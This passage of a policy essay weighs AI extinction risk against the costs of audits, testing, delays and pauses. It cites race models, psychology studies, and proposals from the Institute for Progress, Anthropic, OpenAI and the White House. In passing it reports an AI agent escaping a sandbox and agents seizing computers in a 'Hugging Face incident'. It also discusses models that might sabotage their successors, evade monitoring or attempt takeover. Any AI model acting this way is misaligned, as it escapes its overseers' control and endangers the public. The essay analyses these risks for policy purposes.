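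Whether they slow down depends on how the risk compares with the profits from racing. Say that both companies' profits would grow 5 percentage points a year faster if both raced than if both kept to the safe pace. Say also that a company whose rival always races gains 10 points a year of growth by racing too. If the yearly risk of disaster stays constant while they race, the model implies:

| Yearly risk of disaster while racing | What the companies do |
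| --- | --- |
| Below 5% | Race |
| 5% to 10% | Race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% | Keep to the safe pace |

In the model, the companies would race even at a 4% annual risk of disaster, which adds up to about a one in three chance over ten years. They consider only the loss of their own future profits, so a risk too small to restrain them can still be intolerable for humanity. Executives who also care about their own lives and their families would be more cautious than the model assumes.

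Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes cooperation harder. If a company can hide a new model for a long time before releasing it, it can build a large lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, by contrast, information made the race more dangerous. The risk in its two-developer example rose from 50% to 67% when both developers knew each other's skill. The results differ because developers in the older model choose once and cannot react later. Real companies can react, so the newer result is probably the better guide.

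Gan models a race among three companies, using the AI Futures Project's 18-month scenario. If the companies followed a common rule chosen to serve their joint interests, they would take 69 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. One company slowing down alone would have much less effect, because its rivals would slow only part of the way. In this model, the accord of September 2026 would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much from speed as before.

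Gan chose the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the speed he had already assumed. The model therefore offers an explanation for fast racing but doesn't predict it. It also can't reproduce that speed if the risk at full speed is below about 12%, so it doesn't directly apply for someone who puts the risk at 1%.

### How people judge extinction

Psychology may explain part of the neglect. For *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber surveyed 2,507 people drawn from the British public, the American public and British students. Participants agreed that humanity should prevent its own extinction, but most did not consider extinction uniquely bad.

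One of the experiments repeated Parfit's comparison, but with a catastrophe that kills 80% of people instead of a war that kills 99%. Of the participants who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought, as Parfit did, that the bigger difference was between killing most people and killing everyone.

Small changes to the question changed the answers. Extinction was uniquely bad to 44% of people when the question was about zebras instead of humans, and to 47% when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. A large majority found it uniquely bad when told that survivors would go on to build a much better world. The researchers concluded that people mostly think about the immediate deaths and suffering, and think about the lost future only when something draws their attention to it.

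This may not be a mistake, since philosophers disagree about how much future generations count. But it explains little of the neglect, because someone who considers extinction only a little worse than the death of 80% of humanity still has a very strong reason to prevent it.

In a 1997 experiment that may be more relevant, David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 if the disease threatened 15,000 people, but 100,000 if it threatened 290,000. People seemed to care about the share of the problem that the institute would solve, even though each life saved was worth the same in both cases. Safety research does badly by that standard. A project that lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.99% would save 800,000 lives in expectation, but it would solve only 1%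 of the problem.

People also often ignore small probabilities or overreact to them. Wilkinson pointed out that some will pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a loss. Others offered far more than the average loss in laboratory auctions that Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey described in 1993. The public reaction to AI risk looks similar, with years of indifference followed by a week of panic. But the laboratory sums were small, and none of the three studies asked about AI.

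### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Some critics think the risk of extinction already gets too much attention, at the expense of harms AI is causing now, such as biased decisions, misinformation and the loss of privacy. A 2023 editorial in Nature made this argument, and so have the researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of existential risk makes people less concerned about AI's present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than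 about catastrophe to begin with.

This is good evidence that ordinary people can worry about both. But the experiments measured people's concern just after they read a few headlines, and critics often worry more about legislators, journalists and funders. A parliamentary committee that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for discrimination by hiring software.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, look for signs of this in politics. They reconstruct the critics' argument as the claim that talk of extinction attracts investment, gives executives too much influence, lets companies steer debate toward the future, and leads politicians to do the same. They find little evidence for any of these effects. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several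 laws on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed the bill aimed at catastrophic risks.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased material from training data, for example, may do little to prevent a loss of control. Their political evidence consists mostly of examples from 2023 and 2024, before extinction became a mainstream subject. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risk. The distraction argument could still prove right about what happens after September 2026, but its supporters have not yet shown that attention to extinction has displaced work on anything else.

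### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Critics also suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful, or to get regulations that small competitors cannot afford. Many people read Hubinger's September post as either a blunder or marketing because it came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as Axios reported.

Coxon had little to gain. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he left two months before he would have received any of his shares. Employees who stayed may have more to gain, but telling investors that a company has no plan for controlling its future product is unlikely to help sell shares. Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products.

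The suspicion about regulation is harder to dismiss, because safety rules can protect large companies whatever their motives. But the industry is not united. Greg Brockman, a founder of OpenAI, helped fund Leading the Future, which aimed to discourage regulation. And in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a company that wants to be more careful can benefit from rules that also bind its rivals, so its request for rules can be both self-interested and sincere.

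Self-interest is a good reason to give less weight to what a company's executives say about the risk. But it could lead them to understate the risk as well as exaggerate it, since people who profit from building AI have a reason to believe it is safe enough to build. Self-interest also cannot explain why superforecasters, most of whom have no stake in these companies, put the chance of extinction above zero.

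## What is worth doing now, while the probability is disputed?

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 10% can both support outside audits, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, better security and government testing, because these measures cost little and governments can drop them if they turn out to be useless. Slowing AI development has much greater downsides. If each year of delay leads to 5 million deaths, a slowdown looks worthwhile once the risk is above roughly 0.1% to 0.3%, provided that people use the extra time to make AI safer.

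### When does it pay to wait and learn?

A developer who waits can still launch later, but nobody can undo a launch that kills everyone. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*. It can justify waiting even when a system is probably safe, but only if new information could change the decision.

Suppose a developer can launch superintelligence now or spend a year testing it first. The tests would detect half of all dangerous systems, and the developer would hold back any system that failed. As in the earlier examples, 5 million people would die during that year for lack of the medicines that AI would bring.

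| | If the risk is 2% | If the risk is 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lives the tests save in expectation (risk × ½ × 8 billion) | 80 million | 4 million |
| Lives lost during the year | 5 million | 5 million |
| Better choice | Wait | Launch |

The two choices are equally good at a risk of 0.125%. Repairing a dangerous system would take more time, but this hardly affects the result. At a 2% risk, the tests would find a danger in 1% of cases, so even a ten-year repair would lead to only 0.5 million deaths on average.

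The year of testing would save nobody if the developer planned to launch regardless of the results. But a shorter test can be worthwhile even if the chance of extinction is 0.1%. Two months of testing that caught a quarter of dangerous systems would save 2 million lives in expectation, while the delay would lead to about 0.8 million deaths.

### How high does the risk have to be?

The table sorts the main proposals by cost and by how easily people could reverse them. The thresholds are rough, and they leave out how rivals might react.

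| Measure | Main cost | Reversible? | Lowest risk at which it looks worthwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside audits, incident reporting, whistleblower protection | Staff time | Yes | Near zero |
| Better security at AI companies | Money and slower work | Yes | Near zero |
| Defenses against cyberattacks and pandemics | Billions of dollars | Yes | Near zero |
| More government testing | $84 million a year | Yes | About 0.001% |
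| A 14-day wait before a new model helps to build the next one | Up to 0.2 million lives | Yes, except for the lost time | 0.06% to 0.3% |
| A slowdown that delays AI's benefits by a year | 5 million lives | Yes, except for the lost time | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| A fifty-year ban | 250 million lives | Yes, except for the lost time | 3% |

The measures in the first three rows have thresholds near zero because they also help against ordinary faults, theft, crime and disease. Government testing is harder to justify without a serious danger from AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, testing would have to save about eight Americans a year in expectation to be worth its cost. That means cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 400 each year if the risk is 0.001%, or by one part in 40,000 if it is 0.1%.

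For the two shorter delays, the lower threshold is based on Gan's assumption that ordinary safety research halves the hazard about every eight months, and the higher one on the assumption that a year of research removes only a fifth of the risk. The risk needed to justify a two-week wait is almost as high as for a year's delay because the shorter wait also adds much less safety. Its advantage is that a company can stop waiting after two weeks if it has learned nothing. If AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, the thresholds for delays would be about 12 times as high.

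### Cheap measures that suit almost any estimate

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published 23 recommendations in 2026 to prepare for AI that automates AI research. It looked for policies that target only serious and irreversible harms, don't slow the spread of existing AI, and are cheap or useful even if the danger never appears. It also wanted to avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that would be easy to misuse.

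Several of the recommendations would give people outside the companies more information about what happens inside them. IFP wants Congress to require companies to report serious incidents and describe how they manage risk, and to protect employees who raise concerns. Members of Congress have already introduced suitable bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report a critical incident within 72 hours, even if it involved a model that only their own staff used. According to IFP, neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident.

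Better information could also settle some of the disagreement about how urgent the problem is. Anthropic's measurements suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend in AI capability, while the research group Epoch AI saw no recent speedup in its independent data as of August 2026. METR later got much closer access to Anthropic and found that AI help was making the company's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). People who rely on published data may therefore be late to notice a dangerous acceleration.

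IFP proposes a minimum budget of $84 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main AI testing body. The money would pay for 184 staff, some of whom would work inside AI companies.

Better security against theft would protect the public even if models never disobeyed anyone. During a recent delay, Anthropic moved staff to security work, then found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Most may have been minor, but finding so many suggests that even a careful company had left a lot of this work undone.

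IFP also wants the government to develop ways of checking whether companies and other countries are keeping an agreement, for instance by building a data center that outsiders can fully inspect. These tools would be of little use without an agreement, but they take time to develop. A government that waited for clear evidence of danger might be unable to verify a slowdown when it needed one.

Seven of the 23 recommendations, which are meant to extend the US lead over other countries, are harder to defend at every estimate of the probability. They include stricter controls on chip exports and enough electricity for new data centers. IFP argues that a bigger lead gives the United States more time to manage the risks. That is true only if US companies use the lead to slow down. If they keep racing each other, more electricity could bring dangerous systems sooner.

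### Resilience, for people who doubt the estimates

People who reject the extinction estimates have their own reasons to prepare. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what the models can do. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence.

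They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience, its ability to withstand a shock and recover, as the most neglected defense against AI risks. People can see the value of resilience without estimating the chance of extinction, because it also protects against other threats. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is safer whether the cause is a criminal, a foreign army, a rogue AI or a burst pipe.

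IFP is more worried about AI risk, but it partly agrees and also recommends spending more on cybersecurity and biosecurity. This agreement is good evidence that these measures are worth taking while the probability is disputed.

Resilience is better protection against misuse than against loss of control. A vaccine works against a virus regardless of who made the virus. But a highly capable AI system trying to take over could adapt to each defense, or get control of the people and computers that run the defenses. Someone who thinks a takeover has a 5% chance should want both resilience and measures that make a takeover less likely.

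### The July 2026 letter

The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", was about this second kind of protection. More than 1,300 employees eventually signed it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists Amodei among the signatories, along with chief scientists and founders of AI companies.

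According to IFP, the letter depends on three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and having the option to slow down is a good response. IFP thinks there is evidence of rapid progress toward automation, but that the other two claims are supported more by argument than by measurement.

The signatories wanted governments to be *able* to slow AI development, which would require far smaller sacrifices than slowing it now. That ability is useful only if governments would use it, so IFP suggests agreeing in advance on which kinds of automated research are too dangerous and how to recognize them. A company that crossed a threshold would have to move staff and computing power to serving customers, building new applications or doing safety research. IFP does not think current automation justifies this, but it worries that without a plan, politicians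 might respond to a frightening incident with something cruder, such as a ban on data centers.

### Three ways to slow development

The AI Futures Project published more specific proposals soon after the letter. The simplest is a temporary pause. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training new frontier models. Companies could still prepare training data beforehand and find cheaper ways to run their existing models.

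This kind of pause is easy to enforce, but it would leave no computing power for safety research. Much of the value of waiting comes from what researchers learn, so a long one would waste much of the extra time. The AI Futures Project considers it a stopgap.

Another option is to set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capability research. Under this rule, the company in Gan's full-speed scenario would have to cut capability research from 50% of its computing power to at most 5% and raise safety research from 5% to at least 25%.

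Regulators can't easily tell safety research from capability research, so the AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used the safety share to improve its models' abilities would then pay for work that also benefited its competitors. But companies might keep their best code out of these experiments, which would make the results less relevant to their most capable models. The group would therefore start with a share of about 5% and raise it once the system worked.

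The third option is to let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would give researchers time to find hidden faults in a model before it could sabotage the training of its successor.

This cap is useful even while people disagree about the risk, because it slows progress very little if AI hardly speeds up AI research. It has the most effect if AI speeds up that research enormously, which is when progress is most dangerous. But auditors would have to judge which uses of a model count as AI research, and companies would have a strong reason to dispute the definition.

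The AI Futures Project is confident that companies should slow down sharply once AI can do all their software engineering. In summer 2026, its members' median estimates of when AI would reach that point ranged from 2027 to 2030. They disagreed about whether a sharp slowdown was already a good idea, but they all wanted to test a moderate one immediately. A trial with a small safety share would require few resources and would show whether the rules work.

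### What Anthropic has committed to

Amodei gave his reasons for slowing down in September 2026, in the first of his two essays on pacing. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could take control of computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He rejects stopping altogether because he thinks authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits. Anthropic has taken some steps itself and asked governments or other companies to do much more.

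| Subject | What Anthropic has done | What Amodei wants from others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | Committed to it in September and has begun | A law that requires it of every frontier developer |
| A wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment | 60 to 90 days |
| Slower development | Postponed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January | Limits that companies in democratic countries agree on, with government support |
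| International cooperation | None of its own | US talks with China, while export controls stay in place |

The evaluators resemble bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. In Amodei's plan, they would also check whether companies keep any promise to slow down. That would make a later slowdown more credible, so the evaluators are useful even to people who think current development is safe.

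Postponing the training run is a bigger concession than the 14-day wait. Amodei says that no safety incident caused the postponement and that Anthropic will extend it if safety and security are not good enough by January. The company had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model.

Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that once AI systems begin improving their successors, six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days at each generation would add at most 84 days in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months. Only the longer waits would give safety researchers the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could make a big difference.

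### OpenAI's proposal and Kaplan's reply

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

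The proposal would measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it did not name a first limit, anyone to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules, so for now it is an invitation to negotiate.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures. But he objected that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks such as writing code and solving science problems.

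His figures show how badly a limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could mislead a regulator. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predicted text almost equally well, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable, scoring 137 to o3's 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

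Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the score by changing their training so that a model predicts text worse without becoming less capable. His most serious objection is that a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. Kaplan would also track a model's abilities once its training is complete, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

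A limit on perplexity might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download and found that capability rose about half as fast when perplexity stayed the same. If this were also true of the leading companies' models, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a cap. Ivanov warns that this is far from certain, partly because companies under a cap would put more effort into other kinds of training.

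### The White House deadlines

The US government has so far set deadlines for oversight, not limits on capability or speed. On December 3, the White House announced dates for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the six companies that signed the September accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the details:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor. It will also announce how it plans to introduce controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
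- By January 31, 2027, minimum standards for those controls will be in place. Each company will also aim to have an independent board committee review whether it is complying with the accord.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gave the same timetable on December 6. The controls are a sensible place to start because they address what went wrong in the incidents of July 2026. But the accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and the companies will hire their own auditors, who may hesitate to criticize a client. A law could fix both problems at little cost.

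### What if rivals do not slow down?

In June 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk, for one, would never agree to it (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Anthropic conceded that month that a company that paused alone would mostly hand the lead to others, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

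There is some chance that AI companies will pause development. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a sandbox, and Anthropic has postponed a training run. But these were short delays that each company chose for itself, and they don't show that all the leading companies would accept a long one.

China is a harder case. In summer 2026 the AI Futures Project put the US lead at about four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped. It expects China to catch up slowly because Chinese companies rely partly on American models and methods, which would also stop improving. A US slowdown could preserve more of the lead if companies used the time to protect their models from theft.

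Audits, testing, security and resilience are worthwhile even if no other country adopts them. A short US slowdown may also be worthwhile if that estimate of the lead is roughly right. A pause of several years would need an agreement with China and a way to verify it, which is a good reason to develop verification tools now.

### What about the benefits people would lose?

This objection is weak against measures that don't delay AI, but strong against a long pause if the risk is only 0.1%. IFP answers that slowing research on more capable models need not slow the use of existing ones. Hospitals and laboratories could get more use out of current AI while they waited for the next generation if AI companies had to devote 70% of their computing power to serving customers.

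That would recover only some of the benefits, because some cures may need more capable models than today's. The nine-month cap does better, since a company could still release a new model to the public immediately.

### Should companies set their own limits?

A company can abandon a limit it set for itself as soon as the limit becomes expensive. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and its 14-day wait is much shorter than the one its chief executive recommends for everyone. The AI Daily Brief says critics of the July letter had a point in complaining that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. Competition explains why a single company hesitates to stop alone, but it also makes voluntary promises unreliable.

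Amodei agrees that companies need outside rules. He wants a federal law on risk assessment, testing and pacing that would still let states go further. Companies would also remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had followed the law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points and adds that liability alone is not enough.

Legal reporting duties, whistleblower protection and government testing are the best answers to this objection, because companies don't control them. Outside evaluators also help if companies can't fire them for reporting bad news. Voluntary waits are better than nothing while Congress decides, but they don't give Congress a reason to delay.

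### Could controls concentrate power?

Whoever has the power to stop dangerous AI could misuse it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow would weaken that protection.

Governments could also abuse their discretion. The AI Futures Project favors capping each company's total risk, for example at 1% a month, but admits that officials could use their judgments of risk to punish a company they disliked. Minimum shares of computing power are harder to abuse, because they apply equally to every frontier developer and auditors can check compliance against records.

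Doing nothing is also dangerous. IFP warns that a company with automated research could build models far more capable than any the public has, and gain great economic power or an advantage in hacking and persuasion. The nine-month cap would reduce this gap, because the public could use a new model before the company's own researchers did. Public reporting and whistleblower protection are the safest measures in this respect, since they make it harder for companies or officials to abuse their power in secret.
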